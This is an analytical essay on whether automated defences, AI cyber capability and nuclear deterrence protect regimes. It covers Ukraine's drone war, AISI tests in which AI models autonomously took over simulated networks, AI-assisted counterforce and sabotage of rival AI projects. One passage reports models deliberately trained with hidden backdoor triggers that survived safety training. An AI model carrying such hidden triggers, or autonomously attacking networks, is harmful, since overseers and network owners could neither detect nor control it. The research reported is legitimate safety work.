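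Both armies rely on China for parts. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that components and raw materials from China reached Russia's main drone factory, in Tatarstan, as it expanded, and that a Chinese state-owned company supplied 46 tonnes of material for making carbon fibre. Ukrainian officials say their industry now makes drone components, but for most of the war Ukrainian manufacturers bought motors, batteries and cameras largely from China. Drone motors also need rare-earth magnets, which come mostly from China. A regime that defended itself with millions of drones might therefore give China as much power over its army as China has over Russia's civilian industry.

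### Shooting down long-range drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities mainly with Shaheds, Iranian-designed, propeller-driven drones that it now builds itself. In spring 2026 Ukraine began using interceptor drones against them on a large scale. According to Harasym and colleagues, interceptors flew nearly 55 per cent more missions in March than in February. Russia answered with a faster, jet-powered version, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. The Ukrainian General Staff's figures for October imply about 3,900.

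| | Conventional drones stopped | Jet-powered drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the war | about 95% | – |
| October 2026 | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November 2026 | 91%, including decoys | 77% |

The figure for earlier in the war comes from the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says*, the October figures from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), and the November figures from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. All these figures are official Ukrainian claims.

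A fall in the interception rate from 95 to 66 per cent lets through almost seven times as many drones, 34 of every 100 instead of 5. An attacker who wants 100 hits then has to launch about 294 drones instead of 2,000.

The cost of stopping each drone also depends on what the defender fires. The cost-exchange ratio is how much one side must spend to counter each dollar the other spends on weapons. Interceptor drones cost a few thousand dollars each, and estimates for a conventional Shahed range from about $20,000 to $50,000. If Ukraine uses two $3,000 interceptors against a $35,000 Shahed, it spends 17 cents for each dollar Russia spent. If it has to use an American Patriot missile, which costs about $4 million, it spends $114 for each Russian dollar. Jet-powered drones outrun many existing interceptors, so Ukraine relies more on fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles to stop them until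 it can build faster interceptors in quantity.

Ukraine cannot make the Patriot missiles it needs to stop ballistic missiles, which interceptor drones cannot catch. In November Zelensky said that deliveries were late and people were dying because of the shortage, according to UA.News' *Ukraine intercepts 70% of jet-powered drones* (2026). Even Ukraine's air defence, one of the most experienced in the world, is therefore not self-sufficient. It is not fully automatic either, because fighter pilots and soldiers with machine guns still do much of the intercepting.

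### The attack on Russia's bombers

Cheap drones can also help an attacker. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked four Russian air bases with 117 small drones launched from inside Russia. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought the number was closer to 20, with about ten destroyed. Satellite pictures showed burned-out Tu-95 and Tu-22M3 bombers, which can carry nuclear weapons and which Russia no longer makes.

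Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised only seven months earlier, allowed for nuclear use if an enemy attacked military sites whose loss would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate. But Russia responded to the bomber raid by firing conventional missiles and drones at Ukrainian cities, as it had for years. It had good reasons for restraint. Most of its long-range nuclear warheads are on submarines and land-based missiles, which the raid did not touch, so it could still have destroyed any enemy. The bombers had also been firing conventional missiles at Ukraine, which made them an ordinary military target.

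The raid is therefore weak evidence of what Russia would do if an enemy threatened its whole arsenal. But it shows that nuclear weapons may fail to deter an attack on some of a country's own nuclear forces. Russia also had one of the world's densest air defence networks, built mainly to stop aircraft and missiles coming from abroad. An attacker can choose among thousands of worthwhile targets in a large country, so even very good automated defences would have to be cheap enough to install nearly everywhere.

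### Forces that cannot desert

Regimes under attack have long depended on soldiers who may not fight. In January 2026 Ukraine's defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave. Russia faced a more serious threat in June 2023, when the Wagner mercenary group took over a military headquarters in Rostov and drove most of the way to Moscow. Few Russian soldiers tried to stop it, and Russia's nuclear arsenal was no more useful than the Soviet one had been during the coup attempt of August 1991. Wagner turned back after its leader made a deal with the Kremlin.

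Machines have begun to take over some dangerous jobs. In April 2026 Zelensky announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without any infantry, the first such case in the war. According to Portal Obronny, he also said that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months, many of which were probably supply deliveries. So far drones have moved many soldiers out of the trenches, but those soldiers are still in the army. Russia's drone force had 101,000 soldiers in the spring and planned to have 165,500 by the end of the year.

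An army of machines would not desert, but it would be controlled by whoever controlled its software and communications. Ukrainian units rely on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX, and have recently faced restrictions on using it in Russian-occupied territory. Zelensky told the BBC that SpaceX had carried out the restrictions on the technical side but that he did not know who had made the political decision. A supplier with that much control could stop thousands of machines at once, which would be worse than most mutinies. A regime could build its own satellites and write its own software, but it would not get the full benefit of troops that cannot desert until it did.

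### Testing AI models on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. One test simulates a company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, the company's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 attempts.

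By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. It also completed a simulated attack on industrial equipment in 3 of 10. AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026, based on shorter, separate tasks rather than the simulated networks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven earlier models, found that performance rose by a similar amount each time computing power was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off.

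The 32-step network was an easy target because its designers had built in a route to success, nobody was defending it, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms. So AISI spent five months building a better-protected network, called Zero Energy, with no built-in route. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would get in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its fastest run took five hours, and the median was about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

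Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reasons not to generalise from Zero Energy. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's own protections, an error in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than intended, and no security staff were there to respond. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

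### How far behind Chinese open models are

A regime without a leading AI company could download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the leading Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 matched models only four months older on short tasks, but on the 32-step network it got about as far as one released almost seven months earlier. At advertised prices, a full attempt on that network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

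A lag of 4 to 7 months may matter a great deal. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model with that lead can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On a well-protected network, that could be the difference between failing every attempt and succeeding every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while GPT-6 Astra, released only a few months later, succeeded in every run it completed.

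Measuring the lag in months also leaves out how reliable each model is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But Kimi K3 reached only step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, according to CAISI (2026), the American government centre that ran the test with AISI. In a separate test using 41 known browser flaws, the leading American models achieved the most serious kind of break-in 20 times on average, and Kimi K3 never did. A regime defending itself with a model like Kimi K3 would face attackers with a much better one.

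### Whether AI favours defenders or attackers

Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before anyone attacks. They have their own source code, can test their systems for as long as they like, and often get access to new models before the public does. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several models to search a test copy of its research platform and fixed several real faults, including one that would have let intruders impersonate other users. An NCSC director told a conference in June that AI was finding flaws in the British government's systems that would once have taken weeks or months to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*). In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, competing AI systems found 54 planted flaws and correctly patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. teiss' *NCSC unveils AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'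 initiative for UK cyber defence* describes the NCSC's plan for a national set of approved AI tools for finding flaws and watching networks.

However, defenders have to install every fix on every machine, because attackers need only one way in. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) cites a Google report that criminals, probably with AI's help, were preparing a mass attack through a previously unknown flaw. Separate AI-assisted attacks have recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark took the shrinking gap between open and leading models as a sign that the balance between offence and defence was about to change, because open models offer nearly the same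 abilities outside any company's control.

Much of the dispute is about how quickly each side acts. Suppose a newly found flaw affects 10,000 machines, and their owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable machines every 30 days. If attackers need 60 days to exploit the flaw, they will find 2,500 machines still vulnerable. If AI shortens that to one day, they will find about 9,800. But if AI also lets owners fix half of the remaining machines every day, attackers will find 5,000 after one day and about ten after ten days. If 500 of the machines are too old to update, those will stay vulnerable indefinitely.

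So AI could favour defenders where systems are modern and well run, and attackers elsewhere. This fits the NCSC's advice that organisations deal with flaws within hours and take offline any old systems they cannot fix or monitor, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A sanctioned regime probably has more of these old systems than other states do, such as the Western software in Russian factories that no longer gets updates. AI might write the missing fixes, but engineers would still have to test them before using them in a power station.

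### Isolated networks and compromised parts

A regime can also reduce its exposure to attack by disconnecting networks from the internet. Disconnecting an old database that few people use does little harm, but disconnecting payment or delivery systems is very disruptive. Since 2025 Russia has often shut down mobile internet across whole regions, saying that this hinders Ukrainian drones. During these shutdowns, card payments, taxis and navigation apps have failed for ordinary Russians. North Korea keeps nearly all its people on a closed domestic network, which avoids some of this danger but gives up most of the internet's potential economic benefits.

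Isolating a network from the internet does not stop every attack. Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010, wrecked perhaps 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges at a plant without an internet connection. Isolated networks also get software fixes later, because someone has to bring them in and check them.

Automation adds hardware and software that a rival could have tampered with before delivery. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, adopted pagers partly because it feared Israel could track its phones. In September 2024 thousands of the pagers, whose manufacture Israel had secretly arranged, exploded, killing at least twelve people and wounding nearly 3,000. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had any. AI models can also contain hidden dangers. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere deliberately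 trained models to misbehave when given a certain signal, and found that standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A regime that made all its own technology would reduce the risk of tampering, but it would have to run its defences on worse chips and weaker models. Foreign technology would make those defences more capable but less trustworthy. The problem gets worse as automation spreads, because a flaw in software shared by every drone can disable them all at once, whereas soldiers rarely all make the same mistake together.

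### A price that keeps changing

Automated defence has made attacking harder most clearly on the ground, where small groups of infantry now struggle to cross land that armoured columns once could. That may be enough to protect a regime from a weakly motivated enemy, as Korea's resistance was in 1871. Russia is more determined in Ukraine and has kept attacking despite its losses.

The difficulty of attacking by air can change within months. Attacks were hard in the spring, when cheap interceptors were beating conventional Shaheds, and became easier in the summer as jet-powered drones arrived. AI has so far probably made cyberattacks easier, at least against networks without an alert security team. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and GPT-6.2 Astra typically took it over for $168.

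This is much less stable than the defensive advantage that Assadi thought might let a community ignore its competitors. To remain hard to attack, a regime would have to respond to each new drone and AI model within months, using technology at least close to its rivals'.

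## Whether an AI lead could disarm a nuclear-armed state

A regime whose air defences and networks fall behind its rivals' can still count on its nuclear weapons, unless a rival finds a way to destroy or block those too. The claim that nuclear deterrence makes regimes immune to outside challengers therefore depends on how well an arsenal would survive an attack by a country with much better AI.

### Accuracy and sensing before AI

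Some of the danger comes from technology older than today's AI. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that technological advances are making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear weapons. In another article, they write that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could have disarmed the other. They think it is no longer safe to assume this about nuclear rivals.

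A missile silo is an underground launch tube that only a very close explosion can wreck. According to the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of the 2017 article, one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each shot is independent, aiming two warheads at each of 200 silos would have left about 166 intact in 1985 and about two in 2017. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that attackers can now aim a third warhead at each silo, which used to be impractical because the first explosions could destroy the warheads behind them. On the same assumption, a third warhead would reduce the average number of intact silos to 0.2.

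Better aim also lets an attacker use smaller bombs. A warhead's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving its miss distance cuts the power it needs to one-eighth. Press says the miss distance has halved roughly twice since the mid-1980s, which would cut the required power to one sixty-fourth. But his estimates of that distance, 183 metres then and effectively about 60 now, imply a cut to about one twenty-eighth. Either way, an attack on silos could kill far fewer civilians than Cold War planners expected, especially if the warheads exploded in the air, which creates little fallout.

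Better sensors make mobile weapons more vulnerable. In 1991, American-led forces had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Since then, the United States has added better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and AI can search their data much faster than human analysts can.

### Finding every weapon

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nikita Lalwani says an attacker could stop a country from retaliating by destroying all its nuclear weapons at once, cutting the links between its leaders and its forces, or shooting down whatever it launches.

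Submarines are the hardest weapons to destroy. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find them by combining clues that mean little separately, such as faint sounds, small magnetic disturbances and surface wakes detected by radar satellites. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. But the defender can jam sensors, play recordings of submarines as decoys, and keep its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that Russia could even put missile submarines in Lake Baikal. An attacker would have to find every submarine, because a single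 one can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Sam Winter-Levy.

Submarines have been less safe in the past than their owners believed. Press says that during parts of the Cold War the United States was following every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, and that Moscow often did not know how vulnerable its fleet was. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at tracking submarines, but says it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union, which had many other weapons.

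Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. A truck that has driven at speed v for time t since an enemy last saw it could be anywhere within an area of up to π(vt)². At 60 kilometres an hour, that area is about 310 square kilometres after 10 minutes and 2,800 after 30 minutes, which is roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. If one warhead wrecks every truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs at least 11 warheads per truck after 10 minutes and 100 after 30. Hills and a lack of roads would reduce these numbers.

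The attacker could avoid most of this waste by correcting a missile's aim in flight. But Press notes that American nuclear missiles generally do not rely on outside signals, partly because an enemy could use the same receiver to corrupt the weapon. The defender's countermeasures are simpler. A truck that drives 50 percent faster more than doubles the area an attacker must cover. Crews can also hide trucks in tunnels or under netting, build dummies, and choose when to move. In a crisis, their government could shoot down the satellites used to find them.

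Silos cannot move, and rivals know where they are. A government that relies on silos has to build more than an enemy can hit, leave some empty as decoys, or launch its missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive.

An attacker has to succeed against nearly all these weapons at the same time. The earlier calculation for 100 launchers, which treated each launcher's fate as independent, gives these chances of destroying whole arsenals of different sizes:

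| Chance of destroying each launcher | 10 launchers | 50 launchers | 100 launchers | 400 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% | almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 67% |

Against 100 launchers, raising the chance of destroying each one from 95 to 99.9 per cent turns an attack that would almost certainly fail into one that would probably work.

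### Cutting communications

Cutting communications, like a new way of tracking submarines, would break the table's assumption of independence, because a single failure could keep a hundred intact launchers from firing. Suppose an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of cutting off communications with every launcher for long enough to find and destroy them all. If it otherwise has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers, the chance of no retaliation rises from 0.6 per cent to about 20 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.006). Another hundred launchers using the same communications would barely reduce that chance.

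A single error that affects many targets can also ruin the attack. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker's AI has mistaken a whole class of decoys for real launchers, the 90 per cent in the table's bottom row falls to about 81 per cent.

Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technological change has made nuclear command systems especially vulnerable. Winter-Levy thinks AI could have its largest effect through cyberattacks on these systems, but he expects governments to defend them better than almost any other network. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Goldstein and Salib's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) points out that the weapons are simple by modern standards and not connected to networks, so hackers would have to attack the systems that transmit launch orders.

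Stopping a government from sending orders to its nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed orders from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Fearon adds that communications can recover, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before then.

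### Stopping the surviving missiles

If its owner strikes first, a missile shield only has to stop the missiles that survive, rather than a full-scale attack. Suppose each launcher carries one missile, the first strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, and the shield has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each surviving missile. Each missile then has a 99 per cent chance of failing to arrive (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8). Against 100 launchers, the shield raises the chance of escaping retaliation from 0.6 to 37 per cent. Press calls this use of a shield mopping up, and says that new ship-based radars are about 35 times as sensitive as older ones, so a few ships could protect a much larger area.

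But 80 per cent would be a remarkable result against a major power. Interceptors have less than half an hour to hit warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among cheap decoys. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, though a rival could stage misleading missile tests to spoil the AI's training data. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering a shield that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

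Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon thinks a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear devices into a rival's cities, the way traffickers smuggle drugs. An AI-run customs service might catch some of them, but the rival could never be sure that none had gotten through.

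### Testing Pimpale's forecast of cheaper weapons

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that disarming a nuclear-armed state has been too expensive so far, but he expects AI to lower the cost. His June 2026 article for AI Frontiers lists six things an attacker must do: prevent the enemy from launching on warning, sink its submarines, destroy its mobile launchers, destroy its silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome its own reluctance to use nuclear weapons. He thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to design and build by the mid-2030s.

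The country with the best AI could then afford huge fleets of radar satellites and underwater drones, tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, and laser satellites that can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface. But the lasers need clear weather, and clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any time.

Pimpale's argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much a defender must spend on interceptors for each dollar its rival spends on missiles. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so the defender spends $10 per dollar. If interceptors cost $100,000 instead, the defender would spend only 10 cents. But that would require a hundredfold fall in price, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold fall, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and leave the two sides spending equally. These prices are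 only illustrations, and real interceptors for intercontinental missiles cost tens of millions of dollars each.

His evidence for a tenfold saving includes the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. The companies spend 28 to 48 per cent of their budgets on research and development, 21 to 22 per cent on administration and sales, and the remaining 31 to 51 per cent on building and launching rockets. Even if AI made research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three. For a tenfold saving, the cost of building and launching would also have to fall by at least two-thirds.

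Some parts could become cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price covers design and testing, spread over few units. Fuel, metals and factory equipment would be harder to make cheaper without better robots, which Pimpale leaves out of his forecast.

Most interceptors in orbit will also be over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. If one in fifty is close enough, a country needs fifty for each missile that its rival can launch from one area at the same time. At $100,000 each, those fifty cost $5 million, and the cost ratio again favours the missile.

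Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. That seems doubtful for China, whose AI models are only months behind American ones. China's shortage of chips would, however, limit how much work its models could do. If AI made missiles and interceptors ten times cheaper on both sides, the original ten-to-one ratio would remain. His scenario is more plausible against a regime that cannot use advanced AI on a large scale.

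Winter-Levy and Lalwani also object that nuclear states will adapt, and can often do so cheaply. A regime does not need AGI to put netting over roads or build dummy trucks. Pimpale replies that a lagging country may pay more for each new silo than its rival pays to defeat that silo. This argument is stronger for silos and submarines than for netting. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further than Winter-Levy and Lalwani, arguing that even an extremely advanced AI might be unable to combine all the sensor data reliably, and that AI could help the side hiding weapons as much as the side looking for them.

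The result may depend on how much warning the defender gets. A defender can watch an enemy launch thousands of satellites and start building countermeasures years before the system is complete, but it may not notice a sudden improvement in the software that analyses data the enemy already collects. Winter-Levy therefore thinks there could be dangerous periods if AI improves faster than governments respond, though he expects armed forces to take much longer than AI developers to change how they work.

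### Whether a leader would trust an untested system

Nobody can rehearse a disarming attack on real enemy submarines and command networks. Fearon argues that such an attack would involve thousands of uncertain steps and that even AGI could not reliably estimate its chance of success.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the smallest gain that would make the gamble worthwhile:

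[I + (1 − π)D] / π

Here π is the chance of disarming the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if the attack fails, and I is the loss from attacking itself. A small doubt about the system matters more than a very high success rate in its simulations. For example, if D is 100 and I is 1, a leader who believes a forecast of 99 per cent success needs a gain of only about 2. If he also sees a 10 per cent chance that the whole system is wrong and the attack would certainly fail, π falls to about 89 per cent and the gain he needs rises to about 13.

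The formula holds only if waiting carries no risk. A leader who thought the enemy was about to launch would compare striking first with the nuclear war he already expected, and might accept much worse odds.

An attacker with an AI lead might settle for destroying most of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Most academic deterrence theorists think destroying even 90 per cent of a large arsenal would make little difference, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. The American government, however, has long favoured damage limitation, because it sees losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. On that view, even an AI lead that couldn't eliminate the whole arsenal could make the attacker's threats more believable.

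Leaders have declined to use such advantages before. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union. Its leaders doubted that the public would accept an unprovoked nuclear attack, and they did not want another war.

### Whether belief alone could coerce

A government might gain from others' belief that it could disarm a nuclear-armed state, even if it never attacks. Pimpale thinks a country known to have this ability could credibly threaten to win almost any war.

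To convince its target, however, the country may have to reveal something about how it tracks the weapons. The target can then change its routes, codes or decoys. If the country keeps its method secret, it can still use the method in a real attack, but the target has less reason to give in. A visible shield of interceptors would avoid this problem, because seeing the shield would not help a rival get through it.

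The two sides may also disagree about who has the advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to judge its effect on the balance of power differently. One state could therefore dismiss as a bluff a threat that its rival considers overwhelming.

Fear could also provoke an attack instead of a concession. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A government convinced it was about to lose its nuclear weapons might attack while it still had them.

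Like Kroenig, Fearon sees a nuclear crisis as a contest in accepting risk, which he compares to an auction. Rulers who expect to die if they lose power will bid very high. A state that is only partly confident it could disarm its rival is therefore more likely to win concessions over a disputed island than to make the regime surrender.

Goldstein and Salib expect an AI leader to benefit even if deterrence survives, because it could win wars in third countries where its nuclear-armed rivals would not risk their own cities to stop it. A regime could lose its allies and foreign bases this way and still be safe at home. They think that if AI does break deterrence, the main danger is what frightened governments will do to preserve it.

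### More weapons, faster launch and treaties

The simplest response for a lagging regime is to build more launchers. If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, going from 100 to 200 reduces its chance of destroying them all from 37 to 13 per cent. Press thinks variety matters too. An attacker that has to hit hardened silos and find moving trucks at the same time faces two different problems, and one breakthrough is unlikely to solve both. He believes a rich country can still build a force that would survive an attack, without greatly expanding its arsenal or having to launch on warning.

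Launching on warning means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. This protects silo-based missiles but leaves very little time to check for a mistake. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that AI would put leaders under even more time pressure and could misread an opponent's signals, particularly because Russian and Western officials understand deterrence differently. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that governments that fear losing their weapons will have to take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. If these pressures raised the chance of a mistaken launch to 0.5 per cent a year, a regime would have almost a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake within 20 years.

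Goldstein and Salib describe even riskier measures. A government could let junior commanders fire without orders, or build an automatic system that launched unless someone regularly stopped it. It could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter, a climate collapse that would harm every country. No missile shield could prevent that, but the regime would also be threatening to destroy itself.

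A treaty would be safer but harder to reach. It could limit satellites, interceptors or the computing power that armed forces use for research. Pimpale sees little reason for the leading country to sign, since most of the benefits would go to its rival. Cutting only nuclear weapons could make matters worse. Lieber and Press oppose further reductions because conventional weapons are improving and could be aimed at the fewer nuclear targets that remained.

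The leader might instead reassure its rival by building what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls active shields, weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. These weapons would have to make up a large part of the leader's forces, and the rival would need proof that operators could not trick them into firing first. An interceptor that works only against missiles already in flight would not be enough, because the leader could strike first with other weapons and then use the interceptor to shoot down the missiles its rival fired in retaliation.

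### Sabotaging the rival's AI

A lagging state could also try to stop its rival from getting so far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world with AI. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on its rival's project and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers or power supply, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

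Hendrycks and colleagues think developers could not reliably protect themselves. Data centres above ground cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. Underground ones would take three to five times as long to build, and insiders and hackers could still damage them. They compare an agreement not to fortify data centres to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

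The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI, doubts that MAIM would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests it against seven conditions for successful deterrence. These include a clear limit whose violation rivals could detect and a threat severe enough to outweigh the gains from breaking it. But AI improves gradually, and even developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A rival would find it even harder to decide when a project had become dangerous enough to attack.

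MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project rather than stop it. Developers can restore a damaged model from an earlier copy, and even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If small attacks failed, the saboteur would have to threaten much wider destruction, which could start the war it was trying to avoid. MIRI prefers limits on chipmaking and large concentrations of computing power, because outsiders could detect violations before anyone builds dangerous AI.

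Delaying a rival's AI project may be enough for a regime that only wants to protect its arsenal. Two extra years could let it build more mobile launchers or replace vulnerable communications, even if the project then recovered. But a sabotage campaign would also give the rival a reason to attack sooner. The regime would need a reliable deterrent during the campaign, so it would have to start before its weapons became vulnerable.

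### Large and small arsenals

An AI lead threatens small arsenals much sooner than large ones. Russia can spread its launchers over about 140 times as much land as North Korea, and also has long-range missile submarines. According to the Belfer Center summary, the strongest countries are likely to keep secure forces while weaker ones struggle to do so. Britain has a strong economy but depends entirely on missile submarines for its nuclear deterrent, usually with only one on patrol, so a breakthrough in tracking them would matter more to it than to Russia.

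Fearon still uses North Korea as his example of a poor country whose nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Its opponents would have to be sure of destroying or stopping almost all of those weapons. If it had 50 launchers with one missile each, and a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of them and missile defences stopped 80 per cent of the rest, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one missile got through. With 400 launchers, the chance would be about 98 per cent.

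A 40 per cent chance of losing a city should deter a government from trying to disarm North Korea if it could safely leave the country alone, but might not if it expected Kim Jong Un to fire his missiles within the hour.

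## Whether a lagging regime can be outgrown

A rival that cannot safely disarm a nuclear-armed regime might still outgrow it so much that its weapons hardly matter. In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He sees this as a route to what Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world completely.

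### How a lead could widen

When two economies grow at the same steady percentage rate, one that starts twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson thinks AGI could change this by making a country's growth rate rise as its economy gets bigger. A country today can invest in more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more people to use them. With AGI and capable robots, it could spend extra output on extra labour, which would produce still more output.

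He illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. Output follows this path if the growth rate at each moment equals k times current output. With k = 0.01, economies of 2 and 1 start out growing at 2 and 1 per cent per period. After 40 periods the larger has reached 2/(1 − 0.8), or 10, and the smaller 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7, so the ratio between them has risen from 2 to 6. After 49 periods it is 51. One period later the formula gives the larger economy infinite output, so energy or something else would have to slow growth before then.

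Davidson also explains the effect as a lead in time. If one country has 50 per cent more output than another and both grow at 3 per cent, it is about 14 years ahead. If both then follow the same accelerating path until output doubles every two years, the 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's output is 128 times the other's.

All this depends on AGI speeding up economic growth enormously. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect a significant speedup, and if they are right, the lead would widen slowly or not at all.

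### Why the leader needs half the world's output

The formula treats each country as a closed economy. If the United States makes a quarter of world output and cuts itself off while everyone else trades freely, the others together form an economy three times as large, and the United States falls behind. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can win by refusing to trade.

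He thinks an AI lead might provide that. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900. If AI made the American economy eight times as large relative to the rest of the world, its share would rise from 25 to 73 per cent. The same increase would take China from about 20 per cent to 67. But one country's rise over four centuries, partly through an empire, is weak evidence for either forecast.

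The United States and its allies may already produce more than half of world output. On Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25 per cent, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. These shares total 50.5 per cent, so without Australia the bloc would lose its majority. If the shares were adjusted for lower prices in poorer countries, the bloc would be well below half.

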